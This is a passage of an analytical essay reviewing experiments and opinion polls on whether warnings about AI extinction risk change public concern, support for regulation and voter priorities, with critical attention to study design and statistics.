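The largest experiments are three that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. That makes 10,800 participants, and nobody took part twice. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

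Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes.

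The extinction headlines raised the average rating for catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. This is a small change, but readers saw only five headlines. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move, or if 14 moved up two points.

In June Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31. That is about 3 percent of the scale's range, compared with about 6 percent for the rise on the five-point scale. The result is also less certain. If the headlines had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing 69 false hypotheses would typically produce three or four that pass this threshold by luck. When they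 adjusted for the number of tests, the 4 percent became 25 percent, so luck remains a reasonable explanation.

The wording of the question is also a problem, because someone may think AI could kill everyone and still consider it very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the February experiment, and from May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The article plots the answers but does not estimate how much the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of extinction, which is what the basic risk claim is about. The experiments show most firmly that headlines make a catastrophe seem more possible.

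Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the distraction hypothesis. If extinction headlines distract people from AI's present harms, people who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
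| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just misses |
| Seriousness if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven changes is negative. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so it deserves some attention, but the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people also rated AI as more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce attention to present problems. She doesn't seem to have been trying to help people who fear extinction. *Worries about AI are usually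 complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, criticized her for contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result on social media.

The experiments can't fully settle the dispute about distraction, because a rating scale lets people report more worry about every risk at once, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which risks to discuss. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the article doesn't give those results.

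In February, the headlines raised the rating for catastrophe by 0.28 and the rating for present harms, which they hadn't mentioned, by 0.18 (first row of the table). Part of the effect may therefore be a gloomier view of AI in general, rather than a new belief about extinction.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran a smaller experiment for a dissertation and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe because somebody misused it or people lost control of it. One focused on the danger, another focused on promising work to reduce it, and the third described the danger first and then the promising work.

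Readers of the frightening article rated the existential risk highest, followed by readers of the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of those who read the frightening article chose 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. That is about 27 people instead of 6 if the groups were equal in size. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1, for an extremely low risk, so the article moved some people away from dismissing the risk.

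The frightening article also increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to oversee AI. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance, so they don't establish the claim in an automatic summary under the post that hope creates greater support for regulation. Johanna's explanation is that readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work, and both beliefs were associated with support for regulation. This fits a remark by a liberal woman in Engagious' focus groups, who asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" even though she liked the proposed rules.

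Johanna's results raise doubts about one of the arguments for leading with jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test scored extinction lowest, expect reminders of death to make people reject a warning. In Johanna's study, readers found the frightening article less credible, but it raised their estimate of the risk more than the other articles did. Both the frightening and the hopeful article also slightly increased people's stated intention to read more about AI risk and to talk to somebody about it within six months.

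The experiment is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and struggling to choose statistical methods. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that with only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the results. One article might have had a better example, for instance. Johanna also attributes much of the effect to fear because readers who reported more fear gave higher risk ratings. But the experiment randomized only which article people read, not how much fear they felt, and someone who already thought AI was dangerous would probably have found the same article more frightening.

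### Who gives the warning, and in what words

Campaigners care a great deal about who speaks for them, but experiments offer limited guidance. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested short texts on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, including a control group. Some texts praised AI's environmental benefits and others described its enormous use of electricity, and each was attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. The source made a significant difference to only one of the outcomes measured, whether people would like a refrigerator with AI in it.

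Messengers may still matter. A scientist and a reporter are both fairly neutral figures, whereas the company heads Engagious quoted left conservatives unconvinced. People may well respond differently to a company head than to a retired general. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have randomly varied who delivers a warning about extinction, so advice on messengers rests mostly on focus groups and intuition.

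The negative text was about electricity, but it also lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect humanity by 10.5 points. As in the Zurich experiments, bad news about one topic seems to have made people more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) give more evidence of this with an experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans through Prolific, the survey website that Hoes and Gilardi had also used, and gave 97 of them excerpts from published articles about AI catastrophes and other large-scale harms. Afterwards these readers had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to the warning itself.

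Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. They also changed the questions about safety testing, so part of the loss of confidence could come from the new questions. Another 718 participants answered the same questions after reading neutral articles, and comparing the two groups would have helped. But the researchers tested the catastrophe packet only by comparing its 97 readers' answers before and after they read it.

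The researchers were mainly interested in those neutral articles. Half the versions described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", and the other half described mechanisms and patterns. The wording made hardly any difference to readers' views. Critics often complain that human terms inflate what people believe about AI. A single reading seems to have little such effect, though years of exposure might have more.

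### Asking the same people before and after

In a pre-post study, researchers question the same people before and after showing them some material. Without a control group, they can't separate the effect of the material from the effect of answering the same question twice. Several figures that campaigners quote come from studies of this kind.

In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each, covering 500 Americans and Dutch people in total, for the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated the chance again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised it by about five points more than articles.

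Participants also listed events that might cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher the second time or added it to the list. By this measure, 26 to 64 percent became more aware, depending on the item, with an average of 40 percent. This overstates the effect, because people who moved AI down the list counted the same as people who didn't move it. If ten people in a hundred would move AI up for no particular reason when asked again, and ten would move it down, the measure would count 10 percent as more aware even after an unrelated video. Anyone who has just watched a video about AI causing extinction will also find it easy to add AI to the list.

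The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items. It added a question about how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Share with increased awareness | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
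| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy in *Time* | not stated | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video on the White House | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article, including its passage on airstrikes, raised the average estimate of extinction risk more than anything else in the set, including a much less notorious *Time* article co-written by Barten, the Observatory's founder. This is weak evidence against the fear that Yudkowsky's article drove people away from the basic risk claim. But the participants had agreed to read whatever the Observatory gave them, and a reader at home can stop reading at the passage on airstrikes.

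The Observatory attributes the differences to trust. More than 80 percent of participants had at least some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55 to 62 percent for Fox News. This is plausible, but the outlets also supplied different content, such as a clip of the White House responding to questions and an interview with a leading AI researcher. The samples were also small. *The Economist* led CNN by two people, and with 50 people per item, a figure of 48 percent is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction.

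Before seeing any material, 6.9 percent of participants in the December 2022 round listed AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 12.3 percent in the April 2023 round. This is an increase of 78 percent, though the Observatory reports it as 178 percent. The question comes closer to measuring salience than the others because nobody had yet mentioned AI to the participants. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT became famous and the pause letter came out. However, the two rounds had different participants, and the earlier one included Dutch people.

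### An evening at Harvard

A public talk gives people far more argument than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

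The 89 participants twice chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Of the participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one. The mean, calculated from each range's midpoint, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

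The people who had known least about the subject moved most.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

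All the groups started from similar estimates, so greater initial worry doesn't explain why people already familiar with the subject moved less. A simpler explanation is that a talk can't persuade people with arguments they have already heard and weighed. The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have judged that they had known very little beforehand.

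The speaker and the moderator wrote the study together. They acknowledge that people who have just heard a case for alarm may feel pressure to report more alarm, even anonymously. Their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the rise, but can't rule out that people answered out of politeness. The tests also can't show what the other half of the audience thought. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and we don't know whether they were unconvinced or had some other reason for not completing the second.

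The audience was also unusually pessimistic before Soares spoke. Its estimate was ten times the median of 5 percent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey. Ninety-three percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and 96 percent agreed afterwards. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument were the closest in the study to the newcomers whom campaigners hope to reach, but they too had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

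### Three minutes of reading

The study with the most impressive percentage has the weakest design. Noah Wilson, who was working on outreach about AI risk, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts and then asked how it had affected them. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific for $125.71. Wilson reports that participants spent about three minutes on average. He also reports that 79 percent said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation.

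Wilson didn't ask people how concerned they were beforehand, so they had to remember how worried they had been three minutes earlier and report how much that had changed. Many people can't do this accurately, and asking how a text changed someone's mind suggests that it did. Someone who has always been worried may also answer "more concerned" to show agreement. His friends had another reason to give that answer, since they liked him and knew what he hoped to find.

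He also calculated an effect size, Cohen's *f*, and concluded that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. But Cohen's *f* measures how much the four groups differed from one another, so it can't show that reading any of the texts had an effect. If every text had raised concern by the same large amount, *f* would have been zero. The differences between the texts weren't statistically significant either, although a story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest.

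Users of a chatbot designed to persuade people about extinction risk could rate how far it had changed their minds. Its maker, MikhailSamin (2025), conceded in *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* that the users who gave ratings might not be typical. Some gave a zero because they already agreed. A couple of AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, which he found suspicious because they were presumably already mostly persuaded.

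### Guessing the aim, forgetting and acting

Participants in any of these studies could have guessed what the researchers were interested in and answered accordingly. The risk is greatest when people answer a question about extinction, watch a video about it and then answer the same question again. It is smaller in the Zurich and Oxford experiments, where each person saw one kind of material and the researchers compared groups. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some participants in online experiments what result the researchers expected. This hardly changed their answers, even when they could earn money by conforming. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain all of Hoes and Gilardi's result, but the same can't be assumed of answers given in a lecture hall or by Wilson's relatives.

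Most participants in the online studies came from Prolific. One reader of Georgiadis's study warned that Prolific's American users are more liberal and better educated than the US population, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, which addresses part of this problem. The results probably also overstate the effect on ordinary readers, who pay less attention than study participants. Hou and colleagues, for example, dropped participants who got more than two of nine questions about the reading wrong.

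None of these studies compared people who had read only a warning with people who had also read a good reply to it, such as Marcus's argument about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Outside an experiment, people who read a warning often come across a rebuttal too. Kestin put objections to Soares, including the possibility that language models will understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because so much of their training data is human writing. But everyone at Harvard heard the objections as well as the case, so nobody can tell how much the objections reduced the effect. Engagious played its participants an optimistic script as well as the warning, and they didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. But that script described benefits and didn't argue that extinction was unlikely.

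Even less is known about whether these changes last. All the researchers measured beliefs during the same session or, at Harvard, on the same evening, and none reported following up with the same people. Georgiadis wrote that, according to earlier research, about half of such effects tend to last. Half of her 40 percent is close to the 22 percent "lasting" conversion rate Barten used to estimate 1.8 million conversions, so his estimate may depend on the same assumption.

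Recent evidence from other subjects suggests that far less than half of the effect lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed an issue with a skilled human persuader or an AI. The researchers contacted 2,782 of them again after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect on attitudes had fallen from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Georgiadis's 6.8-point rise faded at the same rates, between about 0.4 points and 1 point would be left. Extinction may be more memorable than the average political issue, and people who read a warning every week are less likely to forget it. But most of the effect of a single article or video probably fades within a year.

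There is even less evidence on whether exposure leads people to act. Johanna asked what people intended to do, and the Observatory asked whether they would vote for a moratorium. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report how many signed among those who read about extinction or in the control group. Both numbers can be worked out from the data they deposited in a public archive.

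## Whether national opinion has followed the coverage

Even if the effect of one article or video fades within a year, repeated coverage could have a lasting effect on national opinion. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and human survival many times since 2023, and several did so again in the autumn of 2026, when warnings were widespread. Most of their figures can't be compared with one another. The few comparable figures suggest that concern jumped around early 2023, then fell and recovered, without clearly rising above its first peak.

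### What the pollsters asked

YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News from 23 to 27 October 2025. According to SmarterArticles, 53 percent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The London firm Public First put a similar question to 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, the week after Jacob Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk.

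The 53 percent from 2025 and the 63 percent from 2026 don't make a trend, because the two polls asked different questions. They therefore don't support SmarterArticles' conclusion that the September warnings "did move the numbers". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would probably not have called it "somewhat likely" in 2025, but might well have called it a "moderate risk" in 2026. Only the second poll would count that person as worried, even though their view hadn't changed. Counting only the people who chose "significant" or "almost certain" in 2026 gives 37 percent, which would be equally poor evidence that fear had fallen by 16 points.

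Other pollsters' figures vary even more.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
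| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post* | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

The last two polls came about two weeks apart, too short a time for 40 percent of Americans to have stopped worrying, so the gap more likely reflects the different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how concerned people were that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and a person can be somewhat concerned about something she considers remote. The figure in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) counts only people who called the risk high. Extinction came last among the risks ABC News listed,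 well behind hacking (73 percent), the loss of many jobs (65 percent) and people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 percent).

When Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. So many of the 73 percent may have had terrorists or hostile governments in mind rather than the loss of control that most campaigners describe. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll that asked about loss of control more directly. It found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

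Some respondents also agree with almost anything a pollster suggests. In the Yahoo News poll, 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and Android Central reported that 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Those figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents must have said both. The two beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, since people could lose control of an AI less intelligent than they are, but few respondents are likely to have considered that while answering.

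### The same question since 2023

To measure change, pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words. Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics, points out that such data on AI is rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults this question on 3 April 2023, within a week of the headlines about the pause letter. After complaints that earlier questions had primed respondents, including one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", YouGov asked 1,000 more people a few days later. This time it removed those questions, offered eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI couldn't end humanity. The total hardly changed. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November.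 MarketingProfs, a site for marketers, reported the late 2024 result, YouGov (2025) gives two results from 2025, and YouGov (2026) gives one from spring 2026. The last column shows answers to another question YouGov repeated, about AI's effect on society.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race | Expect AI's effect on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | |
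| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.8 points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points, so the 9-point rise from late 2024 to 2026 and the fall before it are probably real. The one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is well within that margin. After three years of open letters, books, sponsored videos and long interviews, Americans were about as concerned as they had been in the week after the pause letter.

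The publicity may still have had some effect. Concern was lowest in late 2024, well after the first wave of warnings, and might have stayed there without later ones. YouGov also took its first reading after ChatGPT and the pause letter had made AI famous, so the series has no baseline from before then. Its latest reading predates both the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of September 2026.

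Two other series start earlier. In Britain, YouGov (2023) had tracked for six years the share of people who named AI among the top threats to human survival, and in 2023 it suddenly rose by 10 points. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in August 2023. SmarterArticles gives the same 52 percent for 2026 and describes concern as "rising steadily" since 2021, but almost the whole rise happened within two years and the figure then stayed flat. Pew's question isn't about extinction, but the pattern is similar to the other two.

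Figures from the Existential Risk Observatory don't fit this pattern. In its surveys, 12 percent of people named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction in April 2023, compared with 34 percent in its latest update. People may have learned to connect AI with extinction without becoming more worried about it. But YouGov (2025) found a much lower share. In August 2025, it let 1,128 Americans pick up to three possible causes from a list, and 16 percent picked robots or AI, while 55 percent picked nuclear war. Seeing AI on a list should make people more likely to choose it, so the gap probably has more to do with whom each organisation surveyed, and when.

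A figure of 45 percent also needs a baseline. When YouGov asked whether "a technology" might end the human race, without mentioning AI, 41 percent were concerned. In the second poll of April 2023, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, yet 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity also fears that humanity will end. Naming a cause makes people more willing to say they are concerned. Some people who say they fear extinction by AI would probably have said the same about any plausible danger on the list.

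The early polls count against Ezra Klein's prediction that extinction would seem less plausible as people got used to chatbots. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Age may explain some of this gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned, and frequent users may have been younger.

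### Telling campaigns apart from everything else

If YouGov repeated its question and found that concern had risen to 55 percent, the result would not show that ControlAI's sponsored videos caused the increase. In 2026 AI agents also broke into a real company, researchers warned the public about their own employers, people read about layoffs, and developers proposed data centres near people's homes. Any of these could have raised concern, and they happened too close together for a few polls to separate their effects.

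In YouGov's polling, concern about extinction rose by 6 points between March and June 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* that spring, but other concerns rose by similar amounts over the same three months. The share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, about growing dependence on technology from 45 to 50 percent, and about the loss of face-to-face contact from 41 to 46 percent. *AI 2027* is unlikely to have made people worry more about losing face-to-face contact. Either people had become more negative about AI as a whole, or YouGov happened to reach a more pessimistic group in June.

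Worry about jobs is an obvious possible reason why fear of extinction fell and recovered, but polls differ on whether that worry rose. YouGov found 35 percent of workers concerned in July 2023 that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay, and 36 percent in April 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of workers concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete fell from 24 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2025, then rose to 30 percent in March 2026. If YouGov is right, workers' worry about their own jobs barely changed and can't explain the shift in fear of extinction. People may still have become more pessimistic about other people's jobs.

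Anger about data centres could also have made people more willing to believe the worst about AI. Talking Points Memo calls the two views "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing", based on how many people hold each. To test this, a pollster would need to check whether the same respondents hold both, and whether people near a proposed data centre fear extinction more than similar people elsewhere.

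Campaigns can also affect how reporters cover events. A reporter who had spent three years hearing about loss of control would have recognised the break-in as an example of it, whereas in 2021 she might have covered it as a cybersecurity story. In that case, the campaigners could claim some of the credit for the break-in's effect, even though they had nothing to do with the break-in itself.

If YouGov asked its question every week, it would be easier to tell what changed people's minds. A jump in the days after 8 September would point to the insiders' warnings, while one in late July would point to the break-in. The break-in is unlikely to have had a quick effect on national opinion, since most people in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of it.

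Randomising places would be better still. A campaign could pick 100 American cities, advertise in 50 of them chosen at random, and survey people in all 100. Suppose concern started at 45 percent everywhere and rose to 52 percent in the cities with advertisements and 50 percent in the others. Everything that happened nationally, including the break-in and the resignations, would account for 5 points and the advertisements for 2. But reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes about 10,000 people in each group, roughly nine times as many as YouGov surveys in a typical poll. The method also works only for publicity that can be limited to certain cities, which is possible for an online video but not for an interview on Klein's podcast.

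### A newsroom experiment and a film about nuclear war

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2017, the political scientists Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them choose when certain stories would run. For each test, a few outlets agreed to report on the same broad subject, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news on that subject, then tossed a coin to decide which week the stories would appear. The other week served as the comparison. They ran 35 of these tests.

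In the weeks with stories, Americans wrote about 13,000 more Twitter posts on the subject than in the weeks without, an increase of about 9 percent of an average week's posts. The researchers report the increase as 63 percent because they compare the whole week's extra posts with an average day's total. The opinions in the posts also shifted by about 2 percentage points in the direction of the articles.

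This is the best evidence that ordinary news coverage can change what a whole country discusses, and a handful of small outlets was enough to do it. It is less helpful on whether coverage of extinction changes what people believe. The researchers counted posts, but most Americans don't post about politics, and some people may post about a subject because an article annoyed them. The researchers also measured effects over days and chose familiar subjects on which people already had opinions. They avoided weeks with big news, whereas warnings about AI got the most attention in September 2026 because there was so much big news.

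Even a media event much larger than a handful of articles can leave opinion largely unchanged. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and survivors in the surrounding countryside sicken and die. William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who questioned the same people before and after, also found only limited effects on political attitudes. Seismic's researchers, however, credit the film with mobilising the public.

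There are good reasons why these studies might have missed an effect. Newspapers had discussed the film for weeks, so some viewers may have changed their minds before the first interview. People also chose whether to watch, so viewers and non-viewers may have differed from the start. Right after the film, ABC broadcast a debate whose guests included Henry Kissinger and other defenders of nuclear deterrence, which may have offset some of the film's influence. And large majorities already supported freezing the number of nuclear weapons, so there were few people left to persuade. A film about extinction by AI would reach an audience with less settled opinions.

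*The Day After* may have influenced Ronald Reagan more than any other viewer. He watched it at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. People who want to influence the powerful like this story, but Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw the film, and the treaty also needed Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The voters who had watched the film re-elected Reagan in 1984, in 49 of 50 states, over an opponent who supported a nuclear freeze.

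### How much voters care

The magazine The Argument asked the same voters about AI extinction risk and about the issues most important to them. Its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

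That leaves about 2 percent of voters who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI among their top two issues. They make up roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. Among all other voters, about 4 in 73, or 5 percent, ranked AI that high. Because the figures are rounded, the true gap could be somewhat larger or nonexistent. Either way, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to treat AI as a leading political issue.

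It would be too harsh to conclude that voters don't care. Each voter could name only two issues, and a mother who can't pay for her son's insulin may put health care and prices first while also worrying about AI. She may also think no candidate would do anything about extinction. The poll was taken before the break-in and the September warnings. AI ranked low in Seismic's 2025 survey too, but higher in the later 15-country poll, which used a different question.

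SmarterArticles offers weaker evidence of low salience. It notes that AI wasn't among the 16 national worries Gallup measured in March 2026, where health care ranked highest. But Gallup chose the list, so AI's absence shows only that Gallup didn't ask about it. Gallup's other regular question, which has people name the country's most important problem in their own words, is a better test.

Staff at The Argument think the salience of AI could change suddenly. Lakshya Jain compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI in the same way. The comparison is limited, because abortion had divided the parties for decades and voters knew which one to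 vote against.

Voters don't yet have that kind of guide on AI. In the October poll for ABC News, 26 percent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 19 percent trusted Republicans more and 49 percent trusted neither. Democrats and Republicans may be diverging on extinction risk. In August 2023, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In October 2026, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. These questions differ, so the caution about 53 and 63 percent applies here too. If the gap is real, it supports Merve Hickok's warning about polarisation, and President Trump's attacks on the idea of extinction risk are a likely reason for it.

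AI did become an election issue in 2026, mostly through data centres. Two thirds of Americans opposed building more of them anywhere in the country, and 72 percent, including 58 percent of Republicans, opposed one in their own community. Less than two weeks before the November elections, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, drawing on the *Washington Post*, reported that AI and data centres had become important in many races, including those for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from Trump's approach, especially his support for data centres.

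Candidates don't usually oppose their own party's president unless they expect to lose votes by supporting him, so this is better evidence of political pressure than any poll answer about concern. But it doesn't show that AI changed anyone's vote. To show that, researchers would have to interview the same voters before and after the campaign, and ask separately about data centres, jobs and extinction. Pollsters have also rarely asked whether people had written to a representative about AI. The best counts come from campaigners' own tools, such as the 2,000 emails that followed one small channel's video.

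### What the public wanted and what Washington did

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI, but few want to stop it altogether. In the September poll for Politico, 48 percent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 to 28 percent and Trump voters by only 44 to 40. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent would stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent would slow development. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

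Politico's wording makes its 48 percent hard to interpret, because a person may think AI is good enough just because she is happy with her chatbot. But wording doesn't always matter much. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent when the question included no arguments, 61 percent when it included technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply.

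People also supported rules for AI but distrusted the companies that had warned them about it. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in those leaders, and 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

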